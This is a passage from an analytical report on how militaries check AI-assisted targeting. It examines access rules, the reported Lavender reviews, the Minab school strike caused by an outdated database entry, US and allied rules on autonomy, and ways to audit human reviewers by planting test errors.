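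The Air Force disciplined 15 people and temporarily took away the unit's intelligence mission. In July 2023 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered tighter control of top secret material and set up an office to oversee monitoring of users' activity. Monitoring can shorten a leak, but it doesn't remove the excess access that makes leaks possible.

The Pentagon still has difficulty finding excess access. In November 2026, the agency that runs its shared networks asked companies for a new system to manage identities and permissions. It acknowledged that the current one relies heavily on broad roles and does not automatically check for conflicting privileges across applications, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system after years of modernization*. A person could therefore have permission to enter an item in one application and confirm it in another, even if each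 application's settings looked correct.

### When the people who know can't get in

Tight limits can exclude the person best placed to correct an entry. Andreasen writes for the Modern War Institute that when American staff put information on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, a company commander, an ally or a drone crew may lose access to it. They may lack a terminal or an account, or the rules may forbid sharing the information with them.

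Each obstacle needs a different solution. Providing a terminal costs money, setting up an account takes an administrator's time, and releasing an item requires someone to judge whether it would expose a source. That judgement should be easy when the item came from the crew's own camera, because the crew already knows everything the restriction would hide. Yet the crew can lose access to its own report once staff enter it on the closed network.

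Suppose a drone crew reports a gun in an orchard, and staff copy the report to a secret map. An hour later the crew sees a truck tow the gun away. The crew can't open the map to remove the entry or see that it's still there. It can send a message to headquarters, but someone there has to find the matching entry and change it. Information can go out of date in the same way when databases don't exchange updates, as with those behind the Minab school strike.

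Users who can't access a record make their own copies of it. In the chain of American systems that Andreasen describes, staff may enter the same target in a command-post application, an intelligence system and artillery control software. If each of three retypings has a 1% chance of an error, retyping alone will introduce errors into about three of every hundred targets that reach the guns.

The table compares what the person at the other end can do with each kind of copy.

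| How the item travels | What the receiver can check | After someone corrects the original |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a shared record | The image, time, source and earlier changes | The receiver sees the correction |
| Screenshot | The part of the picture that the sender included | The old picture stays in the chat |
| Retyped coordinates | Only whether the place looks plausible | Someone has to retype them |
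| Voice call | Whatever the caller can answer from memory | The caller has to contact everyone again |

Copies also make one observation look like several, especially if the retyped coordinates differ slightly. A voice call at least lets the listener ask questions, but nobody can check the answers later unless someone writes them down.

Adding another strict access rule can make information less secure by pushing more of it into private chats. A manager who checks only the official log may see a closed network with few readers and not realize that coordinates are also stored on dozens of phones.

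Some workarounds persist even when permissions are generous. Axios reported that during the July test of NGC2, some soldiers lost parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. A whiteboard is a sensible backup, but each entry needs a time and a name so that someone can merge it into the digital map when the connection returns.

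### How many people should be able to read

Andreasen argues for wider reading access, though he doesn't propose opening every layer to everyone. DELTA's shared records let analysts and crews improve the same entry without waiting for a report to pass through several headquarters.

He also describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian force stopped an American armoured brigade. In his view, the Americans often saw parts of the fight but couldn't share the information quickly enough. One exercise can't show how much access affected the result, since the Ukrainians also had specialised drone crews and years of combat experience.

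One argument for narrow access is that every added reader is another person who might leak and another account to steal. Many people could read the material Teixeira leaked, and it took only one of them to leak it. NGC2 increases the risk by combining data that an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many systems. Once an enemy learns an informant's name, an armed force can't undo the disclosure the way it can correct a wrong map entry.

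A simple calculation shows how the benefit and the risk grow with the number of readers. Suppose each reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a particular error, and a 0.01% chance of exposing the layer in a given year. Both figures are invented.

| Readers | Chance that someone reports the error | Chance of at least one exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
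| 100 | 87% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Expanding access from 10 readers to 100 makes a correction much more likely and adds little risk, while expanding it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds a great deal of risk and almost no corrections. The exact numbers would vary, but the benefit has to level off because a second report of the same error adds little.

Readers also differ in how likely they are to catch errors. A crew flying over the orchard may be almost certain to notice that the gun has gone, while a technician on another continent has no chance. Teixeira's case was an easy one because removing his access to the reports would not have reduced the number of corrections the military received. A unit can often both reduce exposure and get more corrections by moving access from people with no connection to a place to people who can see it.

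The hard cases are items that local people could correct but that would reveal a source if shared. For these, the staff could release a short version with the place, the label, the time of the observation and a reference number. The drone crew could reply "gone at 15:20" to that number, and the software would attach the reply to the original record for a checker to review. The crew would never see the informant's report, and nobody would have to retype the grid reference.

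## Human review in the Lavender reports and the Minab school strike

The most detailed public accounts of people reviewing AI-assisted targets concern Israel's Lavender system in Gaza and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anonymous officials supplied most of the details in both cases. The Israeli military disputes what they said about Lavender, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

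### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender for +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call. According to Common Dreams, he spoke to six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage adds little independent confirmation.

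Lavender marks people, while another Israeli system, the Gospel, marks buildings. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, Lavender is formally meant to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as a potential bombing target, including low-ranking members. The officers said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. In that period it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes.

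Officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, according to a passage reproduced in Longreads (2024). They did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

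The effect of a review that short is easiest to see over the whole list:

20 seconds each: 37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 206 hours

30 minutes each: 37,000 × 0.5 = 18,500 hours

One person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks at 20 seconds each, while ten people would need roughly a year at half an hour each. The army may not have reviewed every name, since 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, not the number the army attacked. Half-hour reviews would still have slowed the supply of targets, and an officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more.

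The army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90% of them accurate, according to Ynetnews. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 did not belong on it. The sample could not show which people those were, so it could not replace checking each person before an attack.

It is also unclear how the unit decided that a prediction was accurate. A drone crew can fly back and check whether a shape under a net is a howitzer, but a photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. The unit presumably compared Lavender's output with other intelligence. If that intelligence came from the same intercepts or informants as Lavender's data, checking the sample would have missed errors common to both.

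Checking a target's sex catches only one kind of mistake. It makes sense if nearly all the militants are men, because a woman on the list would then be there in error. Suppose that the list holds 1,000 people, that 100 of them are wrong, and that 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women:

900 ÷ 980 ≈ 92% correct

Precision rises by two percentage points, and 80 innocent men stay on the list. Even if half of the wrong entries were women, precision would reach only about 95%. A man who shares a militant's name or has taken over a militant's old phone would always pass the check.

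To catch those cases, a reviewer would have to read the reasons for the listing and trace at least one of them to an original record. The officers' accounts don't make clear whether reviewers had access to the raw intelligence. If the officers are right, reviewers didn't have to open it, and 20 seconds is too short to do so.

### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military, the IDF, denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF may attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. IDF procedures also require a separate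 assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF and the officers contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. They conflict less directly on the review itself, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Both descriptions can be accurate if the army relaxed the directives in the first weeks or if officers ignored them. The IDF's statement gives no figure for the length of a review, the number of names or the error rate, so it doesn't address the most specific claims.

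Calling Lavender a database also does not remove the need to check its sources. If software combines several sources into an entry that links a man to Hamas, someone has to open those sources before relying on the entry, whether or not the software includes a predictive model. The independent examination in the IDF's directives would do that, but a quick check of the target's sex would not.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems, although its author thinks the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, a longer review would help only if the reviewer had evidence from outside the tools.

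### The school and its entry in the database

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But in March a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking the Iranian base next to it, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Israel has said that it neither conducted nor vetted the strike, according to Newser. In September,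 Bloomberg published a much fuller account based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays its findings.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Accounts differ slightly on when the site changed. Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school* dates the new fence to between 2013 and 2016. By then, the watchtowers had gone and the site had three public entrances and a sports field. The Washington Post saw dividing walls in images from 2015, while Bloomberg dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. By any of these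 dates, the site had looked like a school for more than seven years before the strike.

The database that the US military uses to develop targets still listed the site as an IRGC facility. People familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a database can record both a site's owner and its building type, but nobody has published the entry.

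An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The DIA oversees both systems. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was not unusual.

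This part of the chain did not require AI. In 1999, an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data based on outdated maps.

### From the database to the strike

Before the war, the military looked for targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and IRGC navy sites were high on the list. Staff put the Minab entry into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets that day. None of these accounts establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

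Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. The proposed target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders. Officials familiar with the inquiry said confidence in the military classification stayed high at each stage. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

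The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images, which show that the walls, entrances and football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older than the report suggests or too poor to show these details, or it may have shown them and nobody recognised a school. A limit on the age of images would not stop an analyst from mistaking a playground for part of a base.

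In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran, including the one that hit the school, after bypassing warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war, according to KEYT. If many entries had the same warning, it would have given commanders little reason to single out the school's. But on CNN's account, the people who approved the strike knew that the evidence was old, so hidden evidence was not the only problem.

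Two further checks could have followed. Target vetting is an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

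According to military experts cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would also customarily have gone over the targets one last time in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have sent the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The experts did not know whether anyone requested this analysis. This order of steps is a weakness because software that is good at finding changes in a building is used only after a person has become suspicious.

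The civilian-harm teams might also have caught the mistake. According to Michigan Public (2026), they help commanders make sure that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists that include schools, and point out areas with many civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to.

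### Who could have caught the error

The table lists the links in the reported chain, with a check that could have stopped the error at each one.

| Link | Check that could have caught it | Could the person see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note stays in a separate tool | Send the note to whoever maintains the target database, and require a reply | The analyst could. Users of the target database could not see the note |
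| Later reviews leave the entry unchanged | Compare the classification with a recent image | Suitable commercial images existed. Nobody has reported whether the reviewers opened them |
| Staff prepare the target from old imagery | Refuse images older than a set age | The age of the image was presumably visible. The school reportedly was not |
| Commanders bypass the warnings | Hold the target until someone renews the evidence | They could see that the data was old, if CNN's sources are right, but not necessarily that the site was a school |
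| Vetting, if it took place | Trace the classification to its source and date | Unknown |
| No civilian-harm specialist looks at the site | Compare the target with maps and lists of schools | The school operated openly, but nobody had the task |
| Lawyers review the target | Ask when someone last confirmed the use of the building | They could see a military classification. It is unclear whether they could see its age |
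| Staff expect Maven to flag old data | Put a known outdated entry into the software and see what happens | Users could not tell from a missing warning whether the software had checked |

A recent image would have been enough at several of these steps, and checking it would have taken little work. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to open a new image of a site and compare it with the classification.

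1,000 targets × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours

Ten analysts could do that in a little over eight hours each. The five minutes is an assumption, and finding a clear image of every site could take longer. Even so, a short delay would probably have been long enough to check the whole list again. Checking only the sites with the oldest evidence would have taken even less work.

Hiding the label until the analyst has judged the image would be especially useful here, because an analyst who has just read "IRGC naval facility" may assume a football pitch is the garrison's sports ground.

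Staffing would have affected a civilian-harm review much more. If the one remaining specialist at Central Command had spent three 12-hour days reviewing 1,000 targets, each would have received about two minutes. The former team of ten would have had about 22 minutes for each, enough to compare a site with a public map and look for signs of children. The old team might still have missed the school if they had concentrated on known residential areas and trusted the label on a walled site beside a base.

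The 2019 note is the most frustrating part of the chain because someone had already done the difficult work. Linking the two systems would help, but could still leave thousands of notes in a queue that nobody reads. A more dependable rule would let any analyst who sees a change of use suspend the site's status as a target until the database's owner replies. Some valid targets would stay suspended during a crisis, though a commander could restore one by sending a drone or ordering a new image.

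### What staff expected of Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to identify outdated information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

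Both sides can be right about their own part. A supplier that never promised to check the age of the data broke no promise when its software didn't check it. But an officer looking at one clean map drawn from more than 150 data inputs could easily assume that the inputs had been checked against each other. The experiments on automation bias mostly concern people who accept a wrong answer from a machine. Here the software may have given no answer about the age of the entry, and the staff apparently took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

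Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a source from Bloomberg's report who said that Palantir built tools after the strike to "re-review underlying intelligence" and flag factors that would disqualify a target. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it might not have found the school. Software that searches only linked databases could not have read the 2019 note, although it could have flagged that the newest image was seven years old.

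The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This seems well worth doing because it uses information from outside the military's own records. But public maps are easy to edit, so an adversary could label a missile depot as a kindergarten. A mismatch should therefore prompt a new image rather than automatically remove the target.

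### Whether AI was at fault

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. The wrong classification predated Maven's role in the war, and a compound of this kind would probably already have been on Central Command's target list, which military lawyers review. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career field and said that he could barely find people for those jobs as early as 2017.

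This is a persuasive account of where the error came from. None of the published reports shows that software mistook a school for a base, so the accuracy of Maven's detectors is largely irrelevant. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent image of the site.

It is less persuasive as a full account of why the error got through. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes, which made it possible to prepare a list of 1,000 targets in the time available. With a slower process, planners would probably have had to attack fewer places on the first day. The school might still have been among them, given the priority of IRGC naval sites. But people would have given each target more attention, and nobody would have assumed that software was checking for old data.

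Former officials gave Newsweek a similar explanation in November, saying that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that commands use the systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

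According to the newsletter writer msukhareva, an Al Jazeera investigation raised the possibility that the strike was deliberate. She argues that it was a mistake caused by outdated data. The inquiry's reported findings support her view, though they come from the military that carried out the strike.

### The UN finding, the dead and the unpublished report

A UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the Minab strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. According to NDTV, the mission said the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would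 apply.

Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that American forces clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Which precautions were feasible depends partly on who chose the timing. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets selected in advance is different from striking those that troops find in combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The Minab entry had been in a database for years, and no one was under fire from the building.

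The number of dead is still in dispute.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early count | 175 | 168 schoolgirls |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils: 73 boys and 47 girls |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The early Iranian figures, repeated in Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, also include 95 injured. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, listing 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic besides the pupils, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). With the pupils, the total is 156, which can't be reconciled with 168 dead schoolgirls. The research group Airwars published a list of the victims' names and ages, which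 the Associated Press used in its reconstruction, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the compound.

The Pentagon's report could settle several open questions, including whether vetting took place and which images the reviewers opened. Officials said it had been all but complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Neither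 would necessarily make the whole report public. The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by late November.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the inquiry. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

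### Brief review and a wrong record

The Lavender officers described a review that was too short and addressed the wrong question. At Minab, several kinds of specialist reviewed the target over days, but they all relied on the same classification, so they gave less protection than their number suggested.

Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of catching a wrong target. If each looks at separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is:

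0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If all five reviewers read the same database entry, and the entry contains no sign of a school, the chance that they miss it is close to 100%. A new image might lower that chance, but adding a sixth reviewer would not. High confidence at every stage is therefore weak evidence of care, because each reviewer could cite the previous one's confidence, and all of it was based on an entry that was years out of date.

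More time would have had different effects in the two cases. If the officers' accounts are accurate, a Lavender reviewer with half an hour and access to the raw intelligence could have checked the reasons for a listing. A Minab reviewer with an extra half-hour on the same record would only have read the wrong classification more carefully. A command that finds its reviews unreliable therefore needs to know which records the reviewers opened as well as how long they took.

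Mistakes are also much easier to discover for buildings than for people. Satellite images, witnesses and missile fragments exposed the error at Minab, and journalists had identified the old data within two weeks. After a strike on a man whom software wrongly linked to Hamas, there may be no evidence to contradict the entry, and the army may count him as a militant. A system that lists people can therefore repeat the same mistake for months, and its measured accuracy may be higher than its actual accuracy.

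In both accounts, the demand for targets came first, and reviewers had to work in the time that was left. A command could instead limit its target list to what its staff can verify. Ten analysts who spend half an hour on each target can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so a list of 1,000 would take them just over six days. More analysts or an earlier start would shorten the wait, and an earlier start was possible for a building that had been in the database for years.

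## Testing and auditing the controls

Israeli directives required analysts to examine every target independently, but officers described reviews of about 20 seconds. An inspector who read only the directives would have found nothing wrong. To learn whether a control works, an inspector has to watch how people handle a wrong output and how the software responds to a forbidden request.

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm shows how a control can formally remain in place but barely function. A 2022 plan set it up, and federal law requires the department to run its central office. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that staff had been lost or reassigned, funding for the programme's data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics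 warn* (2026).

### What the rules require

The best-known American rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2023 directive that binds the whole Defense Department. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such weapons must also perform well under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the same department. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a detector that marks lorries on a map seems to fall outside it, even when a commander uses the map to choose targets.

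People often read the directive more broadly. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes it as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement of AI-based systems, which goes well beyond the text. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that even for weapons, the phrase "appropriate levels" has no clear definition. An inspector therefore has no clear standard for judging compliance.

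In January 2025, an executive order made American dominance in AI the goal of US policy, but the 2023 directive stayed in force. Larger changes came on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that binds the department and covers intelligence as well as weapons. The Department of War (2026) lists testing, certification and limits on data sharing among possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The office can order the release of data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", which keeps some form of need-to-know but puts more of the burden on whoever refuses. The public text does not require people to review AI outputs.

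In May, Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-hunting systems and missile interceptors, so an update might still not cover intelligence software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to issue an update. On 16 September, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the department's rule.

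In April the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised joint targeting doctrine that is more relevant to people who check AI output. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

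The department has a much more specific rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September treats AI-written code as "unverified input". The instruction also requires a person to approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and teams to record the models, versions and main datasets they used. An inspector could apply the same requirements to intelligence outputs with very little rewriting.

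Outside the United States, the wording is similarly general. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted in an article on The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls. According to the same article, published Australian doctrine still doesn't define the standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to judge an AI recommendation from an ally's system.

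| Rule | Status | Covers intelligence software? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the Pentagon | No, only weapon systems |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | Yes, but with no public duty to review outputs |
| US joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Official procedure, unpublished | Yes, where the software supports targeting |
| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Yes, for written analysis, though it doesn't mention AI |
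| NATO's principles | Political commitment by the allies | Yes, in general terms |
| Australian policy, March 2026 | Binding on Australia's defence organisation | Yes, in general terms |

Congress may strengthen some of these controls. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing weapons review into law, require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", and create a repository of failures and near misses. The testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The House bill, passed on 22 July, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by early October.

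### Measuring verification

None of these rules gives a unit a number to aim for, so it has to choose its own measures. Six are practical.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors that checkers reject or correct ÷ planted errors they see |
| Outputs rejected | Outputs that checkers reject or correct ÷ outputs they check |
| Time per check | Time from opening an item to giving a verdict |
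| Complete provenance | Items with every required field and a working link to the evidence ÷ items in the sample |
| Age of records | Time since the newest evidence behind the entry |
| Spread of corrections | Time from a correction until the last system or device shows it |

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. Suppose two units each check 1,000 outputs and neither rejects a correct one.

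| | Good model, attentive checkers | Poor model, inattentive checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Share of them caught | 90% | 9% |
| Outputs rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs released | 2 | 182 |

Both units report a rejection rate of 1.8%. Planted errors can tell them apart, because dividing the real errors caught by the share of planted errors caught gives a rough estimate of how many there were:

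18 ÷ 0.90 = 20

18 ÷ 0.09 = 200

The average time per check can look reasonable even when most checks are hurried. If a checker spends five seconds on each of 90 items and ten minutes on each of the other ten, the average is just over a minute, although nearly all the items got a glance. The median, five seconds, better represents the typical check. A long check may also mean that the checker left the screen open and walked away. The inspector should therefore look at whether the checker opened the evidence, although checkers who know this can open an image without studying it.

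The unit has to decide what counts as a complete provenance record. If an item needs five fields and staff fill in each one 95% of the time, only about 77% of items will have all five (0.95⁵), assuming the gaps are unrelated. Software may also count "unknown" as a filled field. For AI outputs, Wei and Shu propose logging the model version, the prompt, any human intervention and the result. Even when the provenance record is perfect, the original report may be wrong, so the inspector needs to read some of the originals.

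A record's age should be counted from the date of its newest evidence. If it is counted from the last review, a clerk can make a seven-year-old entry look new by clicking "reviewed", as staff could have done with the school at Minab. Average ages are also misleading, because thousands of recent vehicle sightings will hide one old building entry. A list of the oldest entries that could become targets is more useful.

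To measure how corrections spread, the inspector should make a harmless change to an entry and look for it everywhere the entry appears, including paper lists and tablets that have been offline. Suppose nine systems show the change after two minutes and the tenth after two days. The average is under five hours, but someone could have acted on the old entry for two days. If the tenth system never shows the change and the analyst leaves it out of the calculation, the average falls to two minutes.

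The results of an attack may not be a reliable test of the controls. Annett and Giordano warn that staff may judge the effects through the same data systems that informed the decision. If a map wrongly lists a clinic as an ammunition store, staff who use that map to assess the strike will count it as a success. The correct answers for a test should come from a separate source, such as a visit to the site or an image that the system hasn't processed.

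Units may also neglect these measures because their superiors reward other ones. The 2026 strategy requires metrics for how fast staff deploy AI projects, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A unit that slows down to catch more errors could look worse on speed, and no published metric would give it credit for the errors it caught.

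### How many errors to plant

Suppose an inspector plants 50 errors and the checkers miss five. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 3% to 22%. After this test, a commander still wouldn't know whether the checkers miss one error in thirty or one in five.

Small tests also make it hard to compare units. If a second unit misses ten of 50, its miss rate is twice the first unit's, but the interval for the difference of ten percentage points is roughly −4 to 24, so chance could explain it.

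A run without any misses is easier to interpret. If checkers really missed 1% of errors, they would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If reviewers miss none of 300 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably below 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, an approximation that works only when there are no misses.

These calculations treat every miss as independent, which is rarely quite true. Suppose five checkers each saw ten of the 50 planted errors, and one of them made all five misses. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but hers is 50%. She may need rest or training, whereas five misses spread across the group would suggest a problem with the screen or the procedure.

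A larger sample doesn't help if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. Suppose checkers miss 2% of obvious errors, such as a shadow labelled as a tank, and 40% of subtle ones, such as an outdated building record. If an inspector plants nine obvious errors for every subtle one, but half of the errors in real work are subtle, the inspector will measure a miss rate of about 6% when the real rate is 21%.

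Miss rate in the test: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

Miss rate in real work: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

The most dangerous type of error needs its own count. If 290 of the 300 planted errors are shadows and ten are schools listed as military sites, reviewers could catch all ten schools and still have a true miss rate of up to about 26% for schools. Many units won't have enough realistic examples to get a much more precise estimate, and they should report that uncertainty instead of the more reassuring figure for all 300.

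A unit's past corrections are a good source of test items if the inspector shows them as they looked before someone fixed them. They include only errors the unit noticed, so the inspector should add errors that came to light in other ways, such as when a ground patrol finds a family in a supposed barracks. Small clues can also spoil the test. If every planted image shows summer leaves in November, checkers will learn to recognise the planted images.

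The set also has to include correct items that look equally doubtful, because a checker who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The airport experiments suggested that planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it, so a practice session that everyone knows is a test probably gives a best-case result. To measure performance on an ordinary shift, engineers could send test items through the normal queue and have the software block the verdicts from reaching the live map. This is more realistic but riskier, since one software fault could publish a false target, so the inspector should first confirm that the block works.

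Each new version of a model needs its own test. The 2026 strategy calls for putting the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier released a new version every month, a unit would have to plant ten errors a day to reach 300 for each version. For a staff that checks 1,000 outputs a day, the planted errors would add 1% to the work.

### Auditing access

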